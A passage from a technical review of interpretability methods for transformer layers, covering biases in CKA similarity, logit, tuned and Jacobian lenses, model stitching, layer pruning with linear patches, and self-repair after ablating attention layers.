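CKA can be badly wrong even as a measure of similarity up to rotation, because the standard estimate is too high when there are few inputs and many coordinates. Each input has a large dot product with itself, so the two tables resemble each other along the diagonal even if the layers are unrelated. For two sets of 100 independent random vectors with 4,096 coordinates, the expected value is about 0.98. Debiased estimates correct for this, for example by leaving out the diagonal.

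In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), standard CKA rose when the experimenters added noise to one representation or shuffled the pairing of inputs between the two representations, but debiased CKA did not.

Other errors make CKA too low. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) calculates that CKA between two otherwise identical representations can fall to roughly √(k/P) when one also contains strong, irrelevant noise. Here k is the number of dimensions that carry the signal and P is the number of inputs, so 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs give a CKA of about 0.1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) adds that duplicating some features, or scaling them unequally, changes CKA even when both representations contain the same information.

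According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), a popular debiased estimator can still give very low values for perfectly aligned representations if researchers sample only some of the inputs and neurons. This is a serious problem for brain recordings but less so for transformers, where researchers can read every coordinate. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) states that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists and proposes a different measure that takes scale into account.

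A CKA value comparing two layers is hard to interpret without knowing the number of inputs, the estimator, and whether a few tokens dominate the value. Massive activations make it especially important to check for dominant tokens, because a token whose hidden state has a norm a hundred times larger than the others can determine almost the whole value.

### Similar directions in the weights

Comparing the layers' weights avoids part of this problem. Hidden states resemble each other partly because skip connections copy them forward, but nothing copies one layer's weights into the next. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (Jeong, Paeng and Suh, 2026) compares the direction to which each weight matrix responds most strongly between neighbouring layers, using a cosine that is sensitive to rotation.

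In Llama-3.1-8B, the matrices that read from the residual stream had similar leading input directions in neighbouring layers, except the value matrix in attention, which showed little similarity. The matrices that write to the stream had similar leading output directions. This similarity is better evidence for a shared code than similar hidden states are, because it concerns the directions that layers use.

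Jeong and colleagues studied why hidden states are similar across layers, using 16-layer networks trained on handwritten digits. The average cosine similarity between the hidden states of neighbouring layers was 0.96 with skip connections and a standard activation function, 0.36 without the skip connections, and 0.26 without the activation function. Random directions would give about 0.05. Jeong and colleagues argue that skip connections give neighbouring layers similar training signals, while the activation function ties all layers to the same set of axes.

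However, the result provides little information about distant layers, and the leading direction is only one of thousands. In a small transformer, removing the activation function from the feed-forward steps lowered the similarity of one set of input directions from 0.66 to 0.37 but changed perplexity by only about 3%. A model can evidently work well without such closely aligned directions. The experiment did not test whether the model also became less tolerant of reordering.

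### Similarity as a guide to removing layers

If layers with similar hidden states did the same work, this similarity should show which layers a model can do without. Garcia tested this on Qwen3-8B by using several measures to choose layers, removing those layers and recording the rise in perplexity. The measures included CKA, the two swap distances and Block Influence, which scores a layer by how much it changes the direction of the hidden state. The last column gives the rank correlation between each measure and the damage from removing individual layers.

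| How Garcia chose the layers | First layer removed | Rise, one layer | Rise, three layers | Correlation with damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange distance | 17 | 2.5% | 15.3% | 0.57 |
| Block Influence | 17 | 2.5% | 20.3% | 0.35 |
| Random choice | 10 | 6.6% | 17.2% | – |
| CKA | 7 | 9.6% | 24.3% | 0.35 |
| Replacement distance | 32 | 11.2% | 48.1% | 0.78 |

The layer chosen by CKA led to almost four times as much damage as the one chosen by interchange distance, and more than a random choice. But a single choice is weak evidence. Block Influence, which also depends only on hidden states, led to the same layer as interchange distance. Replacement distance had the highest correlation with the damage but led to the worst choice in the table. With three layers, interchange distance did only slightly better than the random set, although the rise was 10.2% when Garcia took all three from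 layers 15 to 21.

The correlations use all the layers and are more informative, though Garcia measured the damage on only ten text samples. The gap was narrower in Pythia-1.4B, where the correlations were 0.53 for CKA, 0.61 for Block Influence, 0.68 for replacement distance and 0.72 for interchange distance. Swap distances have a built-in advantage because they measure changes in the model's predictions, which also determine perplexity.

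Similarity was an even worse guide to which layers could be removed from Llama-3.1-8B. Removing layers 2, 3 and 5, which were chosen by Block Influence, raised perplexity by 490%, compared with 40% for the three layers chosen by interchange distance. A layer can change the direction of the hidden state very little and still add something that every later layer depends on. This is evidence against treating similar layers as redundant, but much weaker evidence against a shared representation space, because layers that share a space can still do different jobs.

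## Reading intermediate layers with lenses

Similarity measures compare hidden states but don't show what either one means. A lens turns a hidden state from the middle of the model into a next-token prediction, so it can show whether the state is already in the form used at the end of the model.

### The logit lens

The simplest lens comes from nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*. It applies the model's final normalisation and its unembedding matrix W_U directly to the hidden state after layer ℓ:

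LogitLens(h_ℓ) = Norm(h_ℓ) W_U

The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. The logit lens therefore gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped every later layer.

In a 48-layer GPT-2, the earliest layers gave nonsense or rough guesses, and the guesses moved gradually towards the final prediction. When the model had to continue "aut" to complete the word "autoregressive", an intermediate guess was "oreceptor", which only later became "oregressive".

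Nostalgebraist points out that these readings didn't have to work. A model could compute the same function while rotating the vector at every layer, and the unembedding matrix would then produce gibberish from the middle layers. This doesn't happen partly because skip connections favour fixed directions, and partly because weight decay, a training penalty on squared weights, favours many small changes over one large one. Splitting a change of size 1 into ten steps of 0.1 cuts the sum of squares from 1 to 0.1. But small steps make layers less dependent on one another, so weight decay could also produce order tolerance by making layers nearly independent.

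The logit lens fails on some models. Belrose and colleagues got no sensible predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token. They also compared the average probability that the lens and the model assign to each token. The KL divergence between the two was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. For comparison, the same measure between the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B was 0.0068 bits.

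### Readable states and shared codes

The logit lens can work or fail regardless of whether the middle layers share a code. Suppose the unembedding matrix uses only coordinate 1. If the middle layers exchange information through coordinate 2, and the last layer copies the result into coordinate 1, the lens recovers nothing from the middle layers even though they share a code perfectly. Now suppose that an early layer writes its prediction into coordinate 1 and no middle layer uses that coordinate. The skip connections carry the prediction to the end, so the lens works at every depth even if the middle layers share no code.

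Function vectors are an example of directions that later layers use but the logit lens can't decode. Adding one to the residual stream makes a model perform a task, such as giving a word's opposite. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that these vectors steered models even though the lens could not decode them. A trained correction that could rescale coordinates did not improve readability in any of six models. The correction could not rotate the hidden states, though, so the information might still be readable after a rotation.

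### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to handle such changes of direction. Each layer has its own translator, a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The model's own weights stay fixed. Training minimises

E[KL(p ‖ q_ℓ)]

where p is the model's final prediction and q_ℓ is the prediction from the lens. The target is the model's own output, not the actual next token, so the translator gains nothing by learning facts about language that the model doesn't know.

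The vector b_ℓ represents the average contribution of the later layers. The logit lens omits this constant, and some of its failures may come only from that omission.

The need for a different matrix at each layer is better evidence that the code drifts, but it isn't conclusive. Consider a hypothetical 30-layer model in which every layer increases coordinate 1 by 10% and leaves the other coordinates alone. All the layers share a code and can run in any order. Yet the correct translator multiplies coordinate 1 by 6.7 after layer 10 and by 2.6 after layer 20, because it has to reproduce the growth from the layers it skips.

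The tuned lens gave much lower perplexity than the logit lens in models of up to 20 billion weights. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens relies on directions that the model uses. They searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's prediction, then removed the same directions from the model's hidden states. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens's prediction and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89. Later layers evidently use much of what the lens uses. But layer 18 is three quarters of the way through this model, and the test can't identify which later layers respond because it measures only the effect on the final output.

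The tuned lens's training objective also encourages shortcuts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the lens tends to skip to the final answer on prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. A translator can therefore predict the model's output without showing what information is available to the next layer.

### Using one layer's translator on another

The lens experiment closest to the question of reordering applies a translator to a layer it was not trained for. Belrose and colleagues did this for the layers of Pythia 12B and defined the transfer penalty as

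penalty(ℓ → ℓ′) = loss of translator ℓ on layer ℓ′ − loss of translator ℓ on layer ℓ

The loss here is the cross-entropy of the lens's predictions. Penalties were quite low overall, especially between nearby layers.

Belrose and colleagues compared the penalties with changes in the hidden states' covariance matrices, which record how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. They measured the similarity between two layers' matrices C and C′ as

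⟨C, C′⟩ / (‖C‖ ‖C′‖)

Covariance similarity is the cosine between two layers' covariance matrices, each written out as one long vector. Unlike CKA, it usually changes when one layer's hidden states rotate. Two very large coordinates appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison. Without them, the covariances gradually became less similar with depth, often with a sharp change at the final layer. Translators transferred worse between layers with less similar covariances, with a rank correlation of −0.78.

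This looks like a code that changes gradually, so neighbouring layers can use nearly the same code. Covariance alone can't establish that, because it doesn't show what each coordinate means. If two uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance swapped meanings, the covariance matrix would stay the same.

Good transfer between neighbouring layers is also partly unavoidable. Their hidden states are nearly the same, since each layer adds relatively little, and their translators replace nearly the same later layers. A translator could work well on both even if the layer between them encoded its contribution in an entirely different way.

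The penalty can understate mismatch because later layers usually hold more information about the next token. Suppose layer 10's translator has a loss of 4.0 on both layer 10 and layer 14, so the penalty is zero. If layer 14's own translator has a loss of 3.6, the borrowed translator's loss is 0.4 higher, but the penalty doesn't include this difference. Subtracting the loss of the destination layer's own translator would measure mismatch better.

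It might also help explain why penalties were higher for translators trained on layers with the two large coordinates and tested on layers without them than the other way round. The layers without these coordinates come earlier in the model and probably contain less information about the next token, which would raise the loss whatever code they use.

The measured drift hardly seems to be an obstacle to small changes in order. Swapping adjacent layers moves each by one position, where the penalties are lowest. Reversing 20 layers moves the outermost ones by 19 positions, so drift could do more harm. It is unclear how much more, because a translator has to recover the whole prediction, while a misplaced layer only needs the directions it uses to have kept their meaning.

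### Unreadable layers that tolerate swaps

Lad and colleagues applied the logit lens after every layer of GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models and measured the KL divergence between each layer's prediction and the final one. The divergence fell very little before about the midpoint, then fell faster as "prediction neurons" became more common. These feed-forward neurons, whose output weights raise the probability of particular tokens, were most numerous about 85% of the way through the models.

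Lad and colleagues propose that the first half of a model mainly builds features and the second half converts them into predictions, but many layers in the first half tolerate being deleted or swapped with a neighbor. The logit lens works best near the end of the model by construction, because the hidden states there have almost reached the output. Yet swapping the last two layers of a Pythia model severely disrupts its predictions. Being readable with the logit lens is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for layers to tolerate reordering.

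The logit lens reveals little in the earlier middle layers. The shared-space explanation is compatible with this if the middle layers share a code that differs from the output code. Some of the best evidence for such a code comes from displacing feed-forward steps in those same layers.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) examines what individual parts of a model write to the residual stream, which is more relevant to reordering than the accumulated hidden state. In the middle layers, decoding accuracy was about 0.05–0.08 with the raw unembedding matrix and 0.30–0.36 with a learned linear lens. In one example, the learned lens showed the steps leading from "best" to "worst" in the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* from layer 3 instead of layer 9. The paper calls the middle layers the "rotated middle". If these layers all used the same rotated code, they could exchange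 information directly, and the rotation would matter only at the end.

### Linear shortcuts between layers

To find out whether the middle layers do use the same code, researchers need to compare them with one another as well as with the output. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, did this for every pair of layers in a 48-layer GPT-2 and a 24-layer BERT. They took hidden states from 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, one token per sentence, and fitted a matrix A that minimises

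Σ ‖A h_ℓ − h_ℓ′‖²

where ℓ′ is the later layer. They then tested the matrix on 3,000 other sentences and compared it with the identity map, which uses h_ℓ unchanged as the estimate of h_ℓ′.

The fitted map was consistently better than the identity map in both models. In BERT, the identity map failed completely between most pairs of layers. Yom Din and colleagues conclude that treating all layers as working in the same space oversimplifies the computation.

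The gap was similar for predictions. Jumping to the final layer with the identity map is the same as using the logit lens. In GPT-2, the fitted map's top token matched the model's own 28–45% of the time in early layers. The fitted map beat the identity map by more than 20 percentage points at every layer up to 44. In the first ten layers of BERT, the identity map was almost never right. The logit lens therefore misses predictive information already present in early layers, and Lad and colleagues' curves probably understate how much progress the model makes in its first half.

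These results are weaker evidence against a shared code than they seem. Like a tuned-lens translator, the fitted map also approximates some of the skipped layers' computation, so it should fit better than the identity map even if the code never changes. The measure of fit, r², also penalizes the identity map for constant shifts. It equals 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the target. If the later layers only add a constant of two standard deviations to a coordinate, r² for that coordinate falls to −3, even though the differences between texts are unchanged.

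In BERT, a poor numerical match between hidden states at different layers may matter little for reordering. Sun and colleagues found that looped parallel execution sometimes beat the intact model in a BERT of the same depth and width as the one Yom Din and colleagues studied. The comparison is imperfect because Yom Din and colleagues looked only at masked tokens. Still, a layer can apparently do useful work in an unusual position even when the hidden state there is a poor numerical match for its normal input. Subtracting each layer's average hidden state before repeating the test would show how much of the mismatch is a constant shift.

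### Features that recur at different depths

Layers can share a code even if the hidden state as a whole changes between them, as long as individual directions keep their meaning. The single sparse autoencoder in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* can be used to test this, because each of its features has the same direction at every depth.

The researchers measured how widely each feature's activity spread across layers. Over 10 million tokens, the variance in depth for a typical feature was 54–88% of the variance for all features together. A feature active at only one layer would have zero variance. For any single token, however, the variance was only about 1–10% of that feature's overall variance. A typical feature might be active around layer 5 for one token and around layer 15 for another, but seldom at both depths for the same token.

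This partly answers the objection that skip connections merely carry features forward. If that were the whole explanation, a feature active at layer 5 would usually still be active at layer 15 for the same token. Instead, different layers seem to write in the same directions for different tokens, as the shared-space explanation predicts. However, the autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest features of each hidden state, so a feature can go uncounted while remaining in the residual stream. A feature may also mean different things at the two depths, even if its direction is the same.

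The researchers also passed the hidden states through tuned-lens translators before training the autoencoder. They expected features to span more layers once the hidden states were in a more similar form. For single tokens, activity spread across somewhat more layers, but the overall figure fell to 37–41%. So the drift that the tuned lens corrects is probably not the main reason features are active at only a few layers at a time. However, the translators are trained to match predictions and may distort features that have little effect on the next token.

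*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) checks meaning more directly by comparing automatically written descriptions of matched features in different layers. The descriptions had an average similarity of 0.682 when the features' directions matched very closely and 0.157 when they matched poorly. But the close matches were overwhelmingly features for single tokens, such as the names "Cruz" and "Matt". The examples come from layers 5 and 6, and the skip connection could easily have carried a name from one layer to the next.

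Outside language, features can be much less persistent. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports that in Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, only 2–3% of the features at any layer matched one at the next layer. No feature from the first layer lasted beyond layer 11. Some of these mismatches may come from the method, since separately trained autoencoders can divide up the same information differently. Training two autoencoders on the same layer would show how many. If Geneformer turned out to tolerate reordering with almost no persistent features, that would be strong evidence against the shared-space explanation.

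### The Jacobian lens

A newer lens measures what later layers do with a direction. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which replaces the layers after ℓ with the matrix

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

J_ℓ is the Jacobian of all the later layers together, averaged over a thousand prompts and including effects on later tokens. The lens applies J_ℓ, then the normal unembedding steps. Setting J_ℓ to the identity gives the logit lens.

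The readouts were noisy in roughly the first third of the model, then showed abstract concepts until the last layers, where they showed the output the model was about to produce. Gurnee and colleagues also found that Jacobian-lens directions interact with the weights of earlier and later layers more broadly than other directions do. They interpret these directions as a common format that many circuits write to and read from. Of all the lens results, this one fits the shared-space explanation most directly, because it concerns the connections between layers as well as the hidden states. But it applies only to a limited part of the representation, which excludes most of the model's features.

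*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method also selects for directions whose effects grow through the layers and stay similar across tokens and contexts. If a direction raises a word's score by 1 in half of all prompts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens does not detect it. The paper also proves that a selected direction can account for an arbitrarily small share of the variance in hidden states. A shared format among these directions is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the residual stream.

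How well a lens works may also depend on the model. In *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, the Jacobian lens recovered the model's top next token less well than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested, on 60 prompts. Recovering the next token is not quite what the Jacobian lens is for, since it averages over effects on later tokens too. The logit lens gave the correct token a median rank between 1 and 43 at every layer, out of about 50,000 possible tokens, so in this model the eventual answer was often near the top long before the last layer. To test for a shared code more directly, experimenters could take the Jacobian-lens direction for a word at layer 10, add it to the residual stream at layer 20, and compare its effect with that of layer 20's own direction for the same word.

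## Connecting one layer's output to another layer's input

A lens maps a hidden state directly to the model's output. To test whether one middle layer can use another's output, experimenters have to connect the two layers and run the rest of the network. This method, called stitching, began as a way to compare separate networks.

### Joining two networks

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, asked whether two image classifiers capture the same information. They connected the early layers of one network to the late layers of a second through a small map, and trained only the map. If the hybrid classified images about as well as the second network had on its own, they treated the two representations as equivalent.

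Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned this into a measurement. If B₁ is the early part of the sender, A₂ the late part of the receiver A, and s the map, then

stitching penalty = min_s L(A₂ ∘ s ∘ B₁) − L(A)

L is the loss or the error rate, and the minimum is over a limited family of maps. For transformers, the map was a single linear function applied to every token. Stitching CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random starting weights added at most about 3% error at any layer, even though the CKA between them was sometimes close to zero.

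The map has to be simple, or it could do the computation meant for the sender. To check that their map was simple enough, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network into a trained one and found a high penalty, especially at late layers. Retraining the whole receiver was too permissive, because it could give similar results for a trained sender and a random one. Using no map was too strict, because even two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons would fail the test.

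### Skipping as stitching with no map

Within one transformer, experimenters routinely connect one layer's output to another layer's input without a map between them. Skipping layer 11, for example, stitches layer 10's output to layer 12 with the identity, s(h) = h. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, note that stitching a network to itself amounts to cutting out layers or repeating them.

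Skipping a layer replaces it with the identity map, which has no parameters and so can't translate between formats. If layer 11 moved a feature from one direction to another, a trained map could learn to do the same, but the identity would leave the feature in a direction that layer 12 doesn't read. A trained affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) includes the identity as a special case, so the best affine map can never have a higher loss than the identity on the training data. A successful skip is therefore better evidence of a common format than a successful trained stitch, though it is still weak evidence when the skipped layer adds little.

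Swapping the middle two of four consecutive layers A, B, C, D gives the order A, C, B, D. Like skipping B, this feeds A's output into C. But it also feeds C's output into B, which originally came before it. Skipping B doesn't test this backward connection, so a successful skip doesn't by itself show that a swap will work.

### Maps that succeed without a common code

Trained maps can work well even between layers expected to have little in common. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and stitched every block of each network into every block of all 16. A late layer could be stitched into a much earlier position with high accuracy, although they had expected a layer to fit only its counterpart and perhaps its neighbours. The opposite direction worked less well. Random networks scored poorly almost everywhere, so the maps weren't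 powerful enough to solve the task alone.

Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. Late layers may keep most of the image's detail, or at least the class information that the receiver needs. Alternatively, the map may produce an input that is unlike anything the receiver normally gets but still leads to the right answer, which they call the hacking hypothesis. To test it, they trained other maps to reproduce the receiver's usual hidden states and compared them with the ordinary maps. The ordinary maps' outputs were usually further from those states, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

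Hacking could work in a classifier as follows. Suppose the sender gathers the images of each class into a tight cluster, and no space of fewer than nine dimensions contains all ten cluster centres. An affine map can then send the centres to any ten points, whatever the original directions meant. One of these points could be one that the receiver classifies as a cat, another one that it classifies as a ship, and so on.

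In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) built cases in which the sender and receiver clearly used different information. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale, which it did with 99% accuracy, and another to recognise plain squares of colour. They then assigned each colour to a digit and trained a map on the colour squares alone. The stitched network scored 100% at every layer they tried, although its input contained no digits.

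They also replaced the sender with random noise arranged in clusters, one for each class. When they stitched the noise into an ImageNet classifier, accuracy was about 4–5% at the two earliest positions, 97% at the third and 100% after that. The intact classifier scored 76% on real photographs. In the digit experiments, noisier clusters lowered accuracy, which supports the idea that clustering made the stitch possible.

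In another test, Smith and colleagues cut a single digit classifier in two and rejoined the halves with a trained map. Because both halves came from the same network, the correct translation between them was the identity. The map was instead trained on labels shifted by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8, and the rejoined network learned these labels well, especially when the cut was at a later layer. A trained map can evidently change how the second half classifies a hidden state, even when no translation is needed.

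Stitching did not always work. A network trained on images with altered textures reached at most 49% when stitched into the standard ImageNet classifier. Smith and colleagues note that a failure can mean either that no good linear map exists or that training didn't find one.

This kind of hacking should be harder in a language model. Llama2-7B's residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, so an affine map can send at most 4,097 points to arbitrary destinations, which is too few to cover all 32,000 possible next tokens. The map could still exploit a few common distinctions, and that might not show in a good average score.

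### Stricter tests

One remedy is to train the map to reproduce the receiver's usual hidden states instead of the right answers. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) described this method, called direct matching. Balogh and Jelasity later compared it with training on the classification loss, using ten ResNets and ten small vision transformers. For each layer, they checked whether the layer that stitched best was the correct one, meaning the same layer if both came from one network, or the layer at the same depth if they came from two.

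| Comparison | Chance | Trained on classification loss | Direct matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, ResNet | 12.5% | 63.8% | 100% |
| Same network, vision transformer | 8.3% | 24.2% | 100% |
| Different networks, ResNet | 12.5% | 35.3% | 66.4% |
| Different networks, vision transformer | 8.3% | 10.0% | 11.9% |

With the maps trained on classification loss, a layer often appeared more similar to some other layer than to itself. Training had started from the direct-matching solution, so it had moved the maps away from a sensible one. Balogh and Jelasity then trained detectors to recognise unusual hidden states, which could often separate the stitched states from normal ones completely. This is much stronger evidence for hacking than Hernandez and colleagues had.

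The perfect scores for direct matching are less impressive because the identity map reproduces the target exactly when a layer is matched to itself. Between different vision transformers, direct matching was barely better than chance. Balogh and Jelasity still consider training on the task loss useful for showing that two layers are incompatible. If even a map that can use any shortcut to lower the loss fails to connect them, they are unlikely to share a common code.

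Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that direct matching doesn't fully solve the problem. They trained a sender on CIFAR-10 images with a small pattern of coloured pixels that revealed the class. When they stitched it into an ordinary classifier, the two networks appeared highly similar in the deep layers, whichever way they trained the map.

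Their own test checks whether the two networks are insensitive to the same changes in an image. They start with an image of random noise and adjust its pixels until the sender's hidden state almost matches the one for a real photograph. The receiver may still respond to the two images very differently. They train the map on these artificial images, using the receiver's response to each image as the target, and test it on real photographs. With the pixel-pattern sender, agreement with the receiver's predictions quickly fell to chance. Agreement fell less with a sender that differed from the receiver only in its starting weights.

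Within a single transformer, this test would be informative only for backward connections. If two texts produce the same hidden states for every token at layer 10, they also produce the same states at layer 20, because the later layers receive no other input. A connection from layer 10 to layer 20 therefore can't fail the test. But two texts could differ at layer 10 and match at layer 20, so a connection from layer 20 back to layer 10 could fail.

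In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) also focus mainly on direction. They prove that two representations carry the same information about a task only if good maps exist both ways. A layer's output is computed from its input but may not contain enough information to recover that input. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers, stitching often worked much better in one direction than the other, so they score each pair by its worse direction.

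Swapping layers also requires connections in both directions, so this requirement makes sense for layer order. But it doesn't rule out the clustering trick, because two classifiers that sort images into ten tight clusters could pass both ways while using entirely different cues. Almudévar and Ortega show that a harder task helps, since layers looked less similar when they had to support a choice among 100 classes than among 20 broader groups of the same classes. Predicting the next token requires much finer distinctions than either task, but their experiments didn't include transformers or language.

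Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, tries to limit the comparison to information that a network uses. The method rotates the hidden states of two networks, swaps only selected parts between them, and checks whether behaviour changes as it should. Grant shows that ordinary stitching can draw on directions in the hidden states that don't affect the behaviour of the network they come from. The experiments compared separate models, mostly small ones trained on counting tasks, but the same method could compare two layers of one model.

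### Format mismatch and missing computation

When a skip does damage, the next layer may be receiving information in the wrong format, or it may lack something that the skipped layer would have computed. Comparing an identity connection with a fitted affine map gives a way to divide the loss:

L_identity − L_intact = (L_identity − L_fitted) + (L_fitted − L_intact)

The first bracket estimates format mismatch, and the second estimates missing computation. If the loss is 2.0 for the intact model, 2.6 with the identity connection and 2.2 with the fitted map, then format mismatch accounts for 0.4 of the 0.6 increase in loss and missing computation accounts for 0.2.

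The formula doesn't cleanly separate format mismatch from missing computation, because a fitted map can also perform some of the skipped layer's computation, as in the linear shortcuts. If the layer adds half of coordinate 1 to coordinate 2, an affine map can do the same, so the formula counts all the damage as format mismatch. The opposite error can occur when a layer recodes information nonlinearly. An affine map can't reproduce the recoding, so the formula counts the damage as missing computation.

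The answer also depends on how the experimenters fit the map. Training it on the model's loss gives the lowest possible L_fitted, but the map may lower the loss in ways other than translating between the layers' formats. Fitting the map to match hidden states directly avoids much of this problem, but a few very large coordinates can dominate the distance being minimised. The model's loss could even be higher with this map than with the identity, which would make the estimate of format mismatch negative. It would be best to report both fits, since no affine map can repair the damage that remains after training on the loss.

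Experimenters could narrow down the cause by testing simpler maps, allowing first only an added constant, then a rescaling, then a rotation, and finally any affine map. If a constant or a rescaling repaired most of the damage, the layers would probably be using the same directions with different averages or strengths. A large further gain from rotation would suggest that the directions had changed.

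### What the language-model results show

The closest measurements come from research on making language models smaller. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025) noticed in *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models* that removing layers leaves the next layer with inputs of the wrong magnitude. Their patch applies a fixed rotation, rescales each coordinate to its usual average magnitude, and rotates back. The rotation spreads out the huge values found on a few tokens, so that one scale factor per coordinate suits more tokens. The table shows accuracy for Llama2-7B with nine of its 32 layers removed.

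| Test | Intact | Layers removed | Layers removed, with patch | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easy | 74.6% | 48.6% | 55.2% | 25% |
| PIQA | 79.1% | 64.4% | 67.5% | 21% |
| HellaSwag | 76.0% | 56.2% | 57.7% | 8% |
| ARC, challenge | 46.3% | 32.8% | 33.5% | 5% |

Some of the damage is therefore a mismatch of scale. The patch can only stretch or shrink the stream along fixed directions, so it can't move a feature to an unrelated direction. Most of the loss remains, and these figures can't show whether it comes from changed directions or missing computation.

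With five layers removed from LLaMA-3-8B, the patched model kept 94.15% of its original score, compared with 90.84% for the best earlier method. Chen and colleagues then trained the patch on the intact model's predictions for 5,000 texts, letting it become any matrix, but the retained score rose only to 95.16%. This should have helped more if the directions had changed much over those five layers. However, the training was brief and began from the rescaling patch, so it may have missed a better solution.

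Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, fitted a matrix to replace a whole run of layers. It acts on only part of the stream:

h_after ≈ y + mT

Here m is the feed-forward contribution of the last layer before the gap, T is the fitted matrix, and y is everything else in the stream at that point. Llama 2 7B kept 92.5% of its average score with a quarter of the model removed and no retraining. Because y passes through unchanged, the method can't convert most of the stream to a different representation. Its success suggests that this conversion isn't necessary, at least across the layers it removed.

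The 92.5% retained score understates the damage. One of the ten tests, CMNLI, has three possible answers, and the intact model scored only 33.0% on it, which is about chance, so removing layers could hardly lower the score. Accuracy on HellaSwag fell from 71.3% to 59.4%. The main comparison also uses competing methods that retrained the model after removing layers, so it doesn't isolate what the matrix gains over a plain identity connection. Fitting the matrix by least squares instead of cosine distance lowered the retained score to 89.9%.

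Shopkhoev and colleagues found that linear maps were no longer enough when they removed more of the model. Missing computation could explain this, but so could a representation that changes nonlinearly across layers. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) replaces the missing layers with a small network trained to reproduce their output. In Shopkhoev and colleagues' comparison, it kept 92.0%, no more than their single matrix. For moderate cuts, a small network therefore seems to recover little beyond what a linear map can, though the two methods differ in other ways.

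All of these studies remove layers and keep the rest in order. *From Layers to Submodules* (2026) replaces individual attention and feed-forward steps that need not be adjacent, but this is still removal. Yom Din and colleagues judged their maps by how well they predicted later hidden states and final outputs, not by how well the model ran from the middle.

No published study appears to have fitted maps between the layers of a reordered language model. No one seems to have compared the identity with a fitted map on the same backward connection either, such as the one from C to B in a swap. It is therefore unknown how much of the damage from reordering comes from format mismatch.

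Experimenters could fairly easily measure how much of the damage from swapping two layers disappears when they fit a map in front of each displaced layer. They would also need to fit the same maps with the displaced layers removed. The maps would be supplying missing computation if they helped just as much without the layers. If they helped much more with the layers present, they would probably be translating the input into a form those layers can use.

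## Redundancy and self-repair after damage

Generic robustness requires the rest of the network to keep functioning when some layers stop working normally. The most direct evidence that it can comes from experiments that remove one component and record how later components respond.

### Measuring repair

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, then converts these scores into probabilities. If the final normalisation factor is held fixed, a token's logit is a sum with one term for each attention head and feed-forward step. Each term is that component's direct effect on the logit. A component can also affect the logit indirectly by changing the outputs of later components.

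Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use this to define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit when experimenters replace a component's output, and ΔDE is the change in that component's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing its effect lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. This measures only how the rest of the model reacts, so it misses passive redundancy. If two heads each add 0.5 and neither reacts when the other is lost, self-repair is zero, even if the remaining head is enough to keep the correct token's logit the highest.

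Rushing and Nanda mostly replaced a component's output with the same component's output on an unrelated text. This avoids a problem with skipping layers, which also removes whatever part of the output is the same for every text.

### Losing a whole attention layer

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues replaced attention layers in the same way in a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For most layers and prompts, the damage was smaller than the replaced layer's direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because later layers would also lose an input they needed.

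Two responses partly compensated for the damage. In one example, replacing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top token, also lowered it less after the damage. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

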